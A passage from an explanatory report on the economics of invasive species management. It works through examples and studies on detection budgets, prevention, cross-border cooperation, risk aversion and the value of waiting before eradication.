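Hudgins and colleagues divided the forest into squares 5 kilometres wide and simulated the beetle's spread between them. In a newly infested square, aerial surveys can detect the beetle after about two years, and it begins to send out long-distance colonists after about five. Crews therefore have roughly three years to find and treat the infestation before it spreads. The simulation compared three ways of choosing sites:

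- *Reactive.* Managers respond to recent detections and short-term forecasts, much as the provinces did.
- *Forecast only.* Managers consider where the beetle will spread in the long run, but not how their own later work will change that.
- *Fully forward-looking.* Managers plan all years together and take account of how treatment in one year affects spread in the next.

Compared with the reactive strategy, forecasts alone reduced the future infested area by 16% to 77%, and full planning reduced it by 65% to 112%. An area cannot shrink by more than 100%, so the 112% is presumably relative to the beetle's expected expansion and means the infestation ended up smaller than it began.

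The gains may be smaller in a real forest. The model randomly drew the squares that beetles from each site could reach, then used that pattern to search for the best plan. An agency would not know the pattern in advance, so it could not target the most dangerous sites as precisely. Hudgins and colleagues present the work as mainly theoretical.

### When the boundary is also a border

A barrier protects the land outside it, which may belong to somebody else. Suppose that at year 20 the example weed is in a district with only 1,200 hectares of suitable land, and that its neighbours own the other 8,800. Even if the weed filled the district at once, the district's own damage would have a present value of $4.8 million, less than the $5.1 million cost of eradication. A district that considered only its own finances would do nothing. The neighbours could pay for the whole eradication and still be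 at least $19 million better off.

Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin (2026), in *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management*, compare two regions that act separately with a single planner who minimizes their joint costs. Each region can remove the invader from its own territory and can restrict arrivals from the other. In region 1, the population x₁ changes at the rate

dx₁/dt = f(x₁) − v₁x₁ + u₁m₂x₂ − u₂m₁x₁

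Here f is natural growth, v₁ is the removal effort, and m₁ and m₂ are the rates at which the invader tries to leave regions 1 and 2. Region 1 lets in a fraction u₁ of arrivals, so u₁ = 1 means an open border.

Removing invaders from region 1 also helps region 2, because fewer are left to migrate. But when region 2 tightens its border control by lowering u₂, the invaders it turns back stay in region 1, so each region's border control protects the region that pays for it and harms its neighbour. The single planner never restricts movement in both directions at once, and restricts it only towards the region where an additional invader would be more costly.

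If the invader grows logistically, it persists in the long run whether or not the regions cooperate. This result partly reflects the assumed costs. Boucekkine and colleagues make complete removal and a completely closed border infinitely expensive, partly for mathematical convenience. They also make the cost of removal depend on the share of the population removed, so removing half of a rare invader costs as much as removing half of an abundant one. Managers stop removing the invader when it is rare because doing so prevents very little damage for the same cost.

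With a strong Allee effect, however, the species dies out under either form of government if both regions start with few enough invaders and migration is slow. For two identical regions, the proof requires the migration rate to be below rA/K, the rate at which a very sparse population declines, where A is the Allee threshold. In simulations, cooperation allows eradication from a wider range of starting populations and lowers the total cost.

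Boucekkine and colleagues apply this to the European Union, which requires strong scientific evidence of harm before it adds a species to its list for joint action. Waiting for that evidence could let a population grow past the threshold below which it would have died out. The argument applies only to species with a strong Allee effect, and the model assumes that everyone knows the threshold and the population in each region.

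Trade can make permanent control unavoidable. *Spatial Management of Invasive Species* (Sanchirico, Albers and colleagues, 2009) models a port and an inland region, with invaders arriving through foreign trade, domestic trade and natural spread. Inspections reduce arrivals, but each halving takes twice as much inspection as the one before, so arrivals never reach zero. Neither region can therefore eradicate the invader while foreign trade continues. The best policy combines inspection, removal and habitat restoration, and taking one of these away can greatly change how the land should be used.

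A non-profit foundation manages the moth programme across nine states under a single budget. Its directors represent the main federal and state partners, and it can move federal money to wherever the moth is most threatening. Sharov and colleagues consider this necessary because the programme "will be only as successful as its weakest link". A state that stopped treating its colonies would let the moth through to its neighbours.

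## How much to spend on prevention and early detection

Every calculation so far starts on the day the manager finds the invader. Finding it sooner makes removal cheaper, but nobody knows when or where the next one will arrive, so managers must pay for searches every year, and most searches find nothing. Prevention has a similar drawback, because inspectors never learn which of the boats or shipments they turned back would have started an invasion. According to Horie and Homans (2007), economists had long studied the choice between preventing invasions and managing established ones, but had only recently begun to study detection, the step in between.

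### What earlier detection is worth

Suppose nobody searches for the example weed, but a farmer notices it in year 20 and the manager eradicates it at once. Removal and the damage up to that point cost $2.15 million, valued at the date the weed arrived. If a search programme finds the weed in year 10 instead, the cost falls to $234,000, a saving of about $1.9 million per invasion. With one arrival every five years on average, earlier detection saves about $380,000 a year.

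A manager should pay at most $380,000 a year for a programme that always finds the weed by year 10. This limit depends heavily on how often the weed arrives and when somebody would have noticed it anyway. It falls to $38,000 a year if the weed arrives once every fifty years, or to about $72,000 if farmers would normally report it in year 15. Epanchin-Niell describes public reports as a key source of new detections and cites studies of weed programmes in which they greatly reduced costs. Teaching farmers to recognize a weed may therefore be a cheap substitute for some of the searching.

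The limit is also a poor guide to the right budget. An agency that spent $380,000 a year would be no better off than one that never searched, and a much smaller programme might find the weed almost as early.

### Choosing how much to search

The best budget is the one at which the last dollar of searching saves exactly one dollar of later removal and damage. To find it, a manager minimizes

yearly cost = S + b × [q(1)C(1) + q(2)C(2) + q(3)C(3) + …]

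S is yearly spending on searches and b is the average number of arrivals a year. C(1), C(2) and so on are the costs of an invasion found one year, two years and so on after it arrives, including the damage up to that point. The q terms are the probabilities of first finding an invasion at each age, and they depend on S.

The probability that a year's search finds an invasion is roughly

p = 1 − e^(−d × A × y)

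where d is the number of search points per hectare, A is the area the invader occupies, and y is the chance that a search point inside that area reveals it. Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species*, use this formula for insect traps, with both the traps and the invasions placed at random.

Suppose crews look for the example weed by inspecting randomly chosen hectares at $200 each, and spot it 80% of the time when it is there. If they inspect 100 of the 10,000 suitable hectares each year, the chance of finding the weed is about 5% in year 5, 23% in year 10 and 78% in year 15. The table assumes that the weed arrives once every five years and that somebody notices it by year 20 even if the crews don't find it.

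| Hectares inspected per year | Search cost | Year by which half of invasions are found | Average removal and damage per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 20 | $429,000 | $429,000 |
| 25 | $5,000 | 14 | $110,000 | $115,000 |
| 50 | $10,000 | 12 | $73,000 | $83,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | 10 | $53,000 | $73,000 |
| 250 | $50,000 | 7 | $41,000 | $91,000 |
| 500 | $100,000 | 6 | $38,000 | $138,000 |

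The best budget is about $20,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of the limit calculated above. Raising it from $15,000 to $20,000 saves about $6,700 a year in removal and damage, but the next $5,000 saves only about $4,000. Finding the weed much before year 10 saves little, because the flat $200,000 charge makes up most of the bill even at year 10.

Searching too little costs more than searching too much. Spending $50,000 instead of $20,000 adds $18,000 a year to the total cost, but spending $5,000 adds $42,000 and spending nothing adds $356,000. USDA Forest Service slides on trapping for the spongy moth in California likewise report that too few traps is worse than too many, and that capping the detection budget raises overall costs.

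The best budget changes proportionally less than its inputs do. If the weed were ten times harder to spot, the manager should spend about $60,000 a year, three times as much. If it arrived a tenth as often, the best budget would fall to about $6,000. The example favors searching because it assumes that every eradication succeeds and that the weed fills each hectare it occupies. But crews who knew that the weed usually arrived along roads could find it sooner for the same money.

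### Models of search and trapping

The first models of this problem balanced the cost of detection against the cost of control. *Optimal detection and control strategies for invasive species management* (Mehta, Haight and colleagues, 2007) models a manager who chooses how hard to search before knowing whether the search will succeed, and then how much control to use. It concludes that the best search effort depends mainly on how easy the species is to detect and on its biology. An earlier conference version recommends intensive searching and control for very damaging species such as the emerald ash borer, and often much less for others.

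Bogich and colleagues (2008), in *To sample or eradicate*, calculate how densely to set traps for isolated colonies of the spongy moth. Their model minimizes the combined cost of trapping and eradication, while most earlier models considered only one of these costs. The model assumes that eradication always works once a manager attempts it.

Isolated colonies keep appearing, so a single search is not enough. In *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes*, Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues (2012) calculate how much surveillance to maintain permanently in a region where this happens. They find that costs fall considerably if managers set more traps where traps are cheap or arrivals are frequent, instead of spreading them evenly.

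The 2013 model covers wood-boring insects and bark beetles that might reach New Zealand through four ports. In the model, eradication can fail, as it did in 21 of the 34 past programmes with known outcomes, and managers attempt it only when the expected savings justify the cost. Nobody knows which species will arrive, so Epanchin-Niell and colleagues define 18 types of insect by how fast they spread and how much they damage timber plantations and city trees. They assume that a new species establishes about once every 15 years, and that a trap inside an infested area detects it 60% of the time.

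The best plan uses about 10,000 traps a year for 30 years, at a present-value cost of $54 million. It cuts the total expected cost, including the traps, by about $300 million, from $776 million to $476 million. Each dollar spent on trapping saves about $6.50 in damage and eradication costs. A much smaller programme of 1,000 traps, placed as well as possible, would bring a net benefit of $227 million, so the other 9,000 add only about $73 million. The published version, *Designing cost-efficient surveillance for early detection and control of multiple biological invaders* (2014), gives the same cost and net benefit for the best plan.

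Spending on eradication first rises and then falls as managers add traps. With few traps, they usually find an insect too late for eradication to be worthwhile. With more traps, they find more populations that are still small enough to be worth eradicating, and with very many traps, those populations are so small that removal is cheap. Tauranga needs the densest trapping because it faces half of Auckland's expected yearly damage in less than a sixth of the area.

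The benefit comes largely from avoiding rare disasters. The model puts 80% of new insects in a low-damage class that reduces timber harvests by 1%, 15% in a medium class that reduces them by 10%, and 5% in a class that halves them. This last class accounts for about half of the expected timber loss, but such an insect would arrive about once in 300 years. Most 30-year programmes would therefore never encounter one, and could look like a waste of money even if well designed.

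Trapping had positive net benefits in every test Epanchin-Niell and colleagues ran, including when they halved the assumed arrival rate or the trap sensitivity. The best number of traps depended most on the discount rate. But the researchers describe many of their inputs as best guesses, and they changed one assumption at a time, so the tests do not cover a case in which insects arrive less often, do less damage and are harder to trap than expected.

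Later work has moved towards the choices agencies make in practice. *Optimal allocation of resources among general and species-specific tools* (Nguyen, Chu and colleagues) compares survey tools that detect many species with tools designed for one. *Cost-efficient Surveillance Allocation Tool (CESAT)* (Epanchin-Niell) describes a model given to the US Department of Agriculture in 2019 to help it divide surveillance money.

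Managers may also want to vary their search effort over time. Epanchin-Niell reports that searching more at the start of a programme can be worthwhile if new arrivals are rare, because populations may have established before anyone looked. Once managers have dealt with those, less searching is enough to catch newcomers.

### Preventing arrivals

The same rule applies to prevention, except that the money lowers the chance of an invasion instead of its size when found. Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002), in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, applied it to zebra mussels, which spread between North American lakes on recreational boats and clog the water pipes of power plants. A prevention programme is worthwhile if

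monthly cost ≤ reduction in the monthly chance of invasion × (W₀ − W₁)

where W₀ is the total future value of the plant's output, after costs, if the lake is still free of mussels, and W₁ is its value if mussels have just arrived.

Leung and colleagues used data from 95 Michigan lakes, 56% of which were still free of mussels after seven years, to estimate the chance of invasion. The monthly chance is therefore −ln(0.56) ÷ 84, or about 0.7%. To estimate the loss, they modelled mussel growth in a typical plant's pipes. Each toxin treatment costs $1.6 million and kills 95% of the mussels, and the cheapest schedule is one treatment every September.

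Reducing the monthly chance of invasion by 10%, from 0.7% to 0.63%, would be worth up to $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year, for one lake with such a plant. These figures imply that an invasion would cost about $39 million in total. By comparison, the US Fish and Wildlife Service distributed $825,000 in 2001 to prevent and control all aquatic invaders in all the country's lakes. Leung and colleagues conclude that prevention was underfunded.

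This conclusion is plausible, but the $324,000 is only what a 10% reduction would be worth. Leung and colleagues had no data on what any prevention method cost or how well it worked. They argue that a full-time inspection station would probably cost less, but don't show that one station would achieve the reduction. A project report from Illinois-Indiana Sea Grant (2019) describes the same lack of data in the western United States, where nobody had good figures on the cost-effectiveness of public education, inspections or boat washing.

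The model's equations also have no discount factor, so losses decades away count in full. If an invaded plant loses about the same amount every year, discounting at 5% would reduce the $324,000 to roughly $200,000. Other omissions lower the figure, because the model counts only damage to industry and leaves out, for example, the native mussels that zebra mussels are wiping out.

In a separate example with an invented invader, Leung and colleagues show how much the planning period matters. Over 25 years, a lake that started with the invader was worth half as much to society as one that started without it and had the best prevention. Over five years, the best policy for the clean lake was to spend nothing on prevention or control, because the model left out losses after year five. An official who expects to be judged within a few years might make the same choice.

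A single prevention measure can block many species, an advantage these single-species models leave out. Epanchin-Niell cites a projection that an international rule requiring treatment of wooden pallets would bring more than $11 billion in net benefits by 2050. Better targeting can also help without a larger budget. In another model she cites, inspecting the riskiest exporters of live plants more often would cut the number of infested shipments entering the United States by a fifth.

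### How cheap control weakens the case for prevention

The value of an invaded lake, W₁, depends on how well managers can deal with the invader after it arrives. In *Optimal Public Control of Exotic Species*, Kaiser and Roumasset model this link for the brown treesnake, which could reach Hawaii from Guam in aircraft and cargo. They first find the least-cost way to control an established population, then use the cost of that control to decide how much to spend on keeping snakes out.

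In a model where some chance of failure remains every year, prevention can only postpone the invasion. Managers should therefore spend on prevention until the last dollar buys just a dollar's worth of delay. If arrivals grow with trade, the best yearly budget changes over time.

Without control, the snakes would eventually number about 39 million and do $1.7 billion of damage a year, mostly through power cuts. Under the best control, managers would hold them at about 1,300, and damage and control together would cost about $99,000 a year. Kaiser and Roumasset left calculating the best prevention budget to future work, but these figures indicate the likely result. At their 3% discount rate, $99,000 a year forever has a present value of $3.3 million, so delaying the invasion by a year is worth at most about $99,000. In 1996, the dog teams that inspected aircraft and cargo leaving Guam cost $1.6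 million a year. If control really cost so little, Hawaii would do better to let the snakes in and keep their number low, although the dogs also protected other places.

The estimated control cost is almost certainly too low. Kaiser and Roumasset based it on the cost of running 300 traps, which cover 3.75 square kilometres, for $73,600 a year. But if 1,300 snakes were spread over Hawaii's 7,800 square kilometres of habitat, an area that size would contain less than one snake on average. Removing the 195 snakes that the population adds each year could then cost more than $14 million, not the $77,000 that their formula gives. The dogs look cheap by comparison. As with miconia, the answer depends on the cost of finding an invader when it is rare.

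Prevention and detection can replace each other in the same way. Without a search programme, each arrival of the example weed costs $2.15 million, so halving arrivals would save about $215,000 a year. With the $20,000 search programme, each arrival costs about $267,000 on average, and halving arrivals would save only about $27,000 a year. An agency that already finds invasions early should therefore expect a much lower return from border inspections. A single ratio for prevention, like the 1:100 on the Victorian diagram, cannot reflect this difference.

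### Whether cautious managers prevent less

Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues (2007) argue in *Take a risk* that risk-averse managers are more likely to favour control than prevention. A risk-averse manager prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Control removes invaders that are definitely there, while money spent on prevention may be wasted, because the invader might never have come or might arrive anyway.

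Finnoff and colleagues used a model of zebra mussels in a lake with a power plant to test how a manager's risk aversion affects the chance of invasion, which starts at 8.28% a year. The manager divides spending between prevention, which lowers that chance, and control, which reduces the mussels after they arrive. The study compared a risk-neutral manager, who cares only about the average result, with three risk-averse ones. At a 3% discount rate, the average yearly chance of invasion was the same with slight risk aversion as with risk neutrality, but 40% higher with moderate risk aversion and 115% higher with strong risk aversion.

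The direction of the result held when they varied six inputs, including the mussels' growth rate and the cost and effectiveness of each method, from 10% to 350% of their starting values. The gap between the managers narrowed for fast-growing invaders, because their damage is more certain and so even a risk-averse manager invests more in prevention. The managers also behaved alike when prevention was so expensive or ineffective that neither used it.

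A simpler calculation gives a different answer for unlikely invasions. Suppose an agency has $10 million, an invasion would cost it $5 million, and a prevention programme would lower the chance of invasion by four percentage points. A risk-neutral manager would pay up to $200,000 for the programme, which is 4% of $5 million. The risk-averse manager in this table values money by its logarithm, so losing half the agency's money is equally bad whatever the starting amount.

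| Chance of invasion | Most a risk-neutral manager would pay | Most a risk-averse manager would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 8% to 4% | $200,000 | $263,000 |
| Falls from 80% to 76% | $200,000 | $155,000 |

A risk-averse manager spends more on prevention than a risk-neutral one when invasion is unlikely, because prevention works like insurance against a rare disaster. If invasion will probably happen anyway, the risk-averse manager spends less, because the likely outcome is paying for prevention and then suffering the invasion with less money left.

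The lake in Finnoff and colleagues' study has a low chance of invasion in any one year, which on this calculation should lead a risk-averse manager to pay more for prevention. But the risk recurs. At 8.28% a year, the chance of invasion is 58% within ten years and 88% within 25, so prevention mostly delays invasion, as it does with the snakes. This may explain part of their result, and so may the fact that control is a safer use of the money. Their finding is therefore more convincing for invaders that keep arriving than for those that might arrive once.

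Their claim that risk aversion lowers social welfare needs a similar qualification, because they measure welfare as average income after costs, which a risk-neutral manager maximizes by definition. If the public is risk-averse, it might reasonably accept a lower average for a more predictable outcome.

The model also does not establish why real agencies spend so little on prevention. Finnoff and colleagues did not measure any manager's attitude to risk, and the five-year horizon in Leung and colleagues' model leads to the same underspending without any risk aversion. A government facing hundreds of potential invaders has less reason to be risk-averse than the manager of one lake, because some of its prevention programmes will succeed even if many turn out to have been unnecessary.

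## Deciding before the size and harm of an invasion are known

The calculations so far assume that the manager knows how much damage the example weed does per hectare and how many hectares it covers. When a real invader is first found, the manager may know neither. Most introduced species never do serious harm, and the first survey may miss much of the infestation.

### How often newcomers turn out to be harmful

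The usual starting point is the "tens rule", a rule of thumb from the 1990s that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive, so about one introduced species in a hundred causes harm. The original evidence came from small groups of species in Great Britain and Australia. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) tested the second step with a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. According to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary by a US research centre involved in the study, the share of established plants that do harm averages 17–25% worldwide, but is as low as 7.2% on some continental mainlands and as high as 33% on tropical islands. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that both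 mammals and birds also succeed as invaders much more often than the rule predicts.

IPBES counts more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500, or close to one in ten, have documented impacts. But nobody has studied the effects of many of the others.

These rates strongly affect whether the example weed is worth clearing. Clearing it in year 10 costs $365,000 and avoids $18.3 million of damage, a benefit-cost ratio of 50. If the weed has only a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, the expected benefit is $1.83 million and the ratio is 5. At one in a hundred the ratio is 0.5, and the manager would do better to leave the weed alone. The break-even chance is 2% in year 10, 5% in year 15, 17% in year 20 and 55% in year 25, so a manager who finds the weed late needs much stronger evidence of harm to justify clearing it.

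A weed that covers 33 hectares is already established, so the one-in-a-hundred figure is too low. Even the lowest rate for established plants, 7.2%, is well above break-even. But these studies count any species with negative impacts as invasive, and few such species would cost $2 million a year. If a typical harmful plant did a tenth of the example weed's damage, a one-in-ten chance of harm would again give a ratio of 0.5.

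Managers can usually improve on the base rate by checking how the species has behaved elsewhere. Suppose such a check flags nine out of ten harmful species and wrongly flags one out of ten harmless ones. If ten of 100 established species are harmful, the check flags nine harmful species and nine harmless ones, so a flagged species has a 50% chance of being harmful. An unflagged species has about a 1.2% chance, which is below the break-even probability in year 10.

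### The value of waiting

A ratio above 1 shows that clearing the weed is better than never clearing it, but the manager could also wait, learn more and decide later. Real options theory studies such choices. It is named after the financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Waiting is valuable when the cost of acting is sunk, meaning it cannot be recovered, and time will reveal something useful. *The effects of variation in management objectives* gives this as the reason it can be best to delay costly measures against pests and diseases.

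Suppose that in year 10 the example weed has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that five years of monitoring would show whether it is. If the weed is harmless, the manager pays nothing. If it is harmful, the damage until year 15 and the clearing in that year cost about $965,000, valued in year 10. The expected cost of waiting is 10% of that, or $96,500, compared with $365,000 for clearing the weed now. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though immediate eradication has a ratio of 5.

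Spread can be irreversible too, which is a reason to act sooner. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flood scatters the seeds during those five years and makes eradication impossible. The manager can solve this problem by starting with the last decision and working backwards:

1. In year 15, a harmless weed needs no action. A harmful weed that is still confined is worth clearing, because the $1.14 million bill is far below the $23.4 million of damage it prevents. If a harmful weed has escaped, the manager has to accept the damage, which has a present value in year 10 of about $18.3 million.
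2. In year 10, the expected cost of waiting is therefore 10% × (80% × $965,000 + 20% × $18.3 million), or about $443,000. This is more than $365,000, so the manager should clear the weed at once.

This method is called dynamic programming, or stochastic dynamic programming when chance affects the outcome, as it does here through the flood. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, valued in year 10.

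| Chance that the weed is harmful | Never clear | Clear now | Wait, no risk of escape | Wait, 20% risk of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $183,000 | $365,000 | $10,000 | $44,000 |
| 10% | $1.83 million | $365,000 | $97,000 | $443,000 |
| 50% | $9.15 million | $365,000 | $483,000 | $2.22 million |

Without the flood, the manager should wait unless the chance of harm is above 38%. With it, the threshold falls to 8%.

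Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, call these opposing incentives the "push" to wait and the "pull" to move quickly. They conclude that waiting is better when a species spreads slowly and predictably, and acting immediately is better when it spreads quickly and unpredictably. The example weed fits this pattern, because if it grew at half the rate, it would cover only 79 hectares after five years, and waiting would be cheaper unless the chance of harm was above about 70%.

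All of this depends on the manager learning something by waiting. With a high-threshold species, years of watching might reveal almost nothing. Studying the species in a country where it is already abundant would teach the manager more, without letting it spread at home.

### Waiting when numbers fluctuate

*An Options Based Bioeconomic Model for Biological and Chemical Control* (Marten and Moore, 2010) applies real options analysis to the hemlock woolly adelgid, an Asian insect that kills hemlock trees in the eastern United States. In its model of western North Carolina, the manager can treat infested trees with an insecticide injected into the soil, release beetles that eat the adelgid, do both or wait. Each treatment has a fixed cost, and the numbers of adelgids and beetles fluctuate randomly.

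The best policy sets a trigger for each treatment. The manager does nothing until the adelgid or beetle population reaches its trigger, then treats heavily enough to move the population well past it, so that a random swing does not soon require another fixed payment. Higher fixed costs widen the gap between the trigger and the target population. In a narrow range where adelgids are almost numerous enough to justify insecticide, the manager should also delay releasing beetles. Beetles alone will be enough if the adelgids decline, but the manager will need insecticide and should release fewer beetles if they increase.

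Marten and Moore simulated 10,000 possible 50-year futures, starting with the adelgid at 5% of its carrying capacity. The best first step was to wait, but usually not for long. In one typical run, the manager released beetles in years 3, 4 and 28. Insecticide was not needed in any run. When the manager could not act until the adelgid reached half its carrying capacity, expected damage stayed higher for many years.

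This is weak support for waiting to see whether a species is harmful, because the manager in the model always knows how many adelgids there are and how much damage they do, and is uncertain only about their future numbers. Marten and Moore do not calculate how much of the value of waiting comes from irreversibility. They prefer beetles on the assumption that the beetles work in the field, which they say it was too early to know.

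### Cacho's switching point

Cacho (2005), in *Invasive Species in Aquatic Ecosystems*, used stochastic dynamic programming to find when eradication is worthwhile. Each year the manager chooses u, the number of hectares to clear, from an invasion that covers y hectares. The lowest achievable cost V satisfies

V(y) = minimum over u of [C(u) + D(y − u) + ρ × average V(next year's area)]

C is the cost of clearing, D is the year's damage on the remaining hectares, and ρ is the discount factor. Next year's area depends on logistic growth and a random disturbance, such as a good or bad season. The same function V appears on both sides because next year's manager faces the same problem with a different starting area. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V and recalculating it until it stops changing.

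The switching point is the size of the largest invasion worth eradicating. In Cacho's main example, 100 hectares are at risk and the switching point is 55 hectares. The manager should eradicate a smaller invasion within eight years and let a larger one spread.

When clearing is expensive, the effect of fast spread on whether to eradicate depends on the damage. At $240 per hectare for clearing and $4 a year for damage, Cacho finds that an invasion that would fill the area in 20 years is worth eradicating up to 17 hectares, while one that would take 50 years is never worth eradicating. If damage is high, the slower invasion is worth eradicating up to a larger size than the faster one.

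Cacho's result that the slower invasion is never worth eradicating is doubtful. That invasion grows by about 20% a year when it is small. Clearing a hectare now costs $240, while leaving it for a year costs $4 in damage plus $240 × 1.2 ÷ 1.05 = $274 in later clearing, at a 5% discount rate. By Olson and Roy's test, a very small invasion should therefore be worth eradicating. Cacho's result may differ because of the way the model was solved numerically.

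Cacho's more useful idea, for when nobody can estimate the damage, is to calculate how much damage would make eradication break even. For a fast invasion of 50 hectares that costs $160 per hectare to clear, the break-even damage is $7.50 per hectare a year. The manager then only has to judge whether the real damage is above or below that figure, which is much easier than putting a price on everything that lives in a reef or wetland.

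### When the size of the infestation is uncertain

In Cacho's model, the manager sees the exact size of the invasion every year. Haight and Polasky (2010), in *Optimal control of an invasive species with imperfect information*, removed this assumption and made monitoring one of the manager's choices. Fackler and Haight (2014), in *Monitoring as a partially observable decision problem*, reproduced and extended their example. In the example, a site has no infestation, a moderate one or a high one, and the manager has only a probability for each. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

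Without treatment, a clean site has a 20% chance each year of becoming moderately infested, and a moderate infestation has a 20% chance of becoming high. Treatment costs 20 units and clears a moderate infestation 80% of the time and a high one 60% of the time. When it fails to clear the site, a moderate infestation remains. A moderate infestation does 10 units of damage a year and a high one does 20. The manager can buy a survey for 4 units that reveals the true state. Without it, the manager has only rough signs, such as casual sightings, which suggest "no infestation" at 50% of clean sites, 30% of moderately infested sites and 10% of highly infested ones.

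Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the site is clean and a 30% chance that it has a moderate infestation, and does nothing for a year. Before any new signs arrive, the probabilities are:

- clean: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%
- moderate: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%
- high: 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

If the signs then suggest "no infestation", the manager multiplies each probability by the chance of that signal in that case and rescales the results to total 100%. The new probabilities are 70%, 28.5% and 1.5%, almost the same as a year earlier, because the good news only offset the growth the manager should have expected in the meantime.

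With these costs, the best policy is to do nothing when the site is probably clean, treat without a survey when it is probably infested, and pay for a survey in between. The manager should never survey and treat in the same year, because treatment always reduces a high infestation and the manager can predict the result well enough without a survey. Haight and Polasky found that free, perfect monitoring would cut expected costs by 20–30% compared with no monitoring.

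In Fackler and Haight's version, the option to buy the 4-unit survey lowers total costs by 7–8% if the manager has no other information, and by 4–6% if public sightings and treatment crews already provide some. Costs are 8–10% higher if the survey describes the site before the year's growth instead of after it, because the information is out of date when the manager next has to decide.

Fackler and Haight also corrected the 2010 paper's mistaken assumption that a method must be more informative if it identifies every state correctly more often. A "high" signal proves that the site is infested, and a moderate infestation produces one 30% of the time with the rough signs but only 15% of the time with a more accurate but still imperfect survey. Letting the manager choose between the two methods cuts costs by about 1%.

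The same approach is useful in South Australia's campaign against branched broomrape. *Optimally managing under imperfect detection* recommends fumigating the soil, the more expensive and more effective treatment, at outlying sites if searchers are good at finding the plant. Treatment can also provide information. *Learning-by-catching*, a study of the brown treesnake, includes what managers learn about the size of a population from trying to control it, which they would not learn by only watching.

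### What it would cost to ignore a sleeper weed

A sleeper weed is one that has established itself but not yet spread far. *The cost of doing nothing about a sleeper weed* (Bourdôt, Buddenhagen and Chu, 2023) examines one in New Zealand, the South American grass *Nassella neesiana*. Its sharp seeds blind livestock and damage their wool, hides and meat. The grass occupies about 3,100 hectares in three regions, but 3.96 million hectares of pasture would suit it.

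Bourdôt and colleagues projected the grass's logistic spread over 200 years with no management. They assumed farmers would have to keep livestock off infested paddocks for three months a year, which would cost them 25% of their earnings there. The slower projection, in which the grass takes 201 years to reach 90% of its range, matches the rate measured in one region between 1987 and 2005. In the faster projection, the grass takes 100 years.

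| Discount rate | Cost of doing nothing, slower spread | Cost of doing nothing, faster spread | Break-even yearly budget, slower to faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | NZ$192 million | NZ$1,160 million | NZ$5.3–34.5 million |
| 5% | NZ$32 million | NZ$227 million | NZ$1.2–10.9 million |
| 8% | NZ$10 million | NZ$39 million | NZ$0.3–2.7 million |

The break-even budget is the most that a programme could spend each year without costing more than the damage it prevents. Bourdôt and colleagues prefer a 3% discount rate because the effects span generations. With slower spread, the estimated budget is about 20 times higher at 3% than at 8%.

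On the land already infested, the study's figures imply a loss of only about NZ$221,000 a year, which has a present value of NZ$7.4 million at a 3% discount rate. A government that counted only this loss would miss the cost of future spread, which is about 96% of the NZ$192 million total.

The estimates also depend on whether they are made region by region or for the whole country. Bourdôt and colleagues argue that regional councils undervalue control because they ignore the benefit to regions the grass has not reached. Their argument is sound, but part of the gap between the regional and national estimates comes from the method. The regional estimates add up to only about NZ$104 million with slower spread, even though they include regions still free of the grass. The national calculation treats the country as one large pasture, so the existing infestation can spread anywhere in it from the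 start.

The study assumes that the grass would spread unimpeded without a coordinated programme. Farmers losing a quarter of their earnings would probably try to control it themselves, which would reduce the damage but add to their costs. The study also assumes that a programme could stop the spread, but does not estimate the cost. Some evidence suggests that control is feasible. Most seeds fall beside the parent plant, and managers in Australia have eradicated local infestations by spraying for seven to ten years. But people can carry the seeds a long way. The grass first appeared in North Canterbury on a farm that had received sheep from an infested property 200 kilometres away.

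### Waiting too long and clearing too much

Suppose an agency finds 100 species, each covering 33 hectares. Ten are as harmful as the example weed and 90 are harmless, but the agency can't yet tell which are which. The table assumes that every eradication succeeds, that watching is free and that the agency can tell them apart by the end of the wait.

| Policy | Total cost, valued at discovery |
|---|---|
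| Clear all 100 at once | $36.5 million |
| Wait 5 years, then clear the harmful ones | $9.7 million |
| Wait 10 years, then clear the harmful ones | $36 million |
| Wait 15 years, then clear the harmful ones | $110 million |
| Never clear any | $183 million |
| Clear the flagged species now and watch the rest for 5 years | $7.5 million |

The last policy uses the check described earlier, which flags nine harmful and nine harmless species.

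A short wait is cheap, but a ten-year wait costs as much as clearing everything. By then each harmful weed covers 988 hectares, close to the size at which Panetta and Timmins consider eradication very unlikely, so the real cost would probably be higher. An agency that requires proof of harm can easily wait ten years, because the proof is often the damage itself. Sims and Finnoff (2013), in *When is a “wait and see” approach to invasive species justified?*, observe that policy typically lags behind detection. They suggest that one reason may be uncertainty, which gives governments an incentive to delay commitments that are hard to reverse.

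Clearing all 100 species wastes $32.9 million on harmless ones, but never acting would cost far more, because clearing a harmless species costs $365,000 while ignoring a harmful one costs $18.3 million. Few agencies could afford to clear everything, though. An agency with $10 million could clear only 27 of them, and if it chose them at random, it would catch fewer than three harmful ones on average.

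Eradication can also do damage. Cacho notes that the chlorine and copper sulphate used against the mussels in Darwin killed everything in the three marinas. The authorities had good reason to think the mussels would be worse, but if the species had been harmless, the only damage would have come from the treatment.

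## What past programmes cost and returned

The models usually favour spending early, while an invader is still rare. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022) report in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* that actual spending has followed the opposite pattern. They used InvaCost, the source of the Japanese damage figures, and counted only reliably documented costs that had actually been incurred. Between 1960 and 2020, invasive species caused $1,131 billion of damage, while management spending was $95.3 billion, about a twelfth as much (both in 2017 dollars).

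| Purpose of the spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before an invasion, such as quarantine and border inspection | $2.8 billion | 3% |
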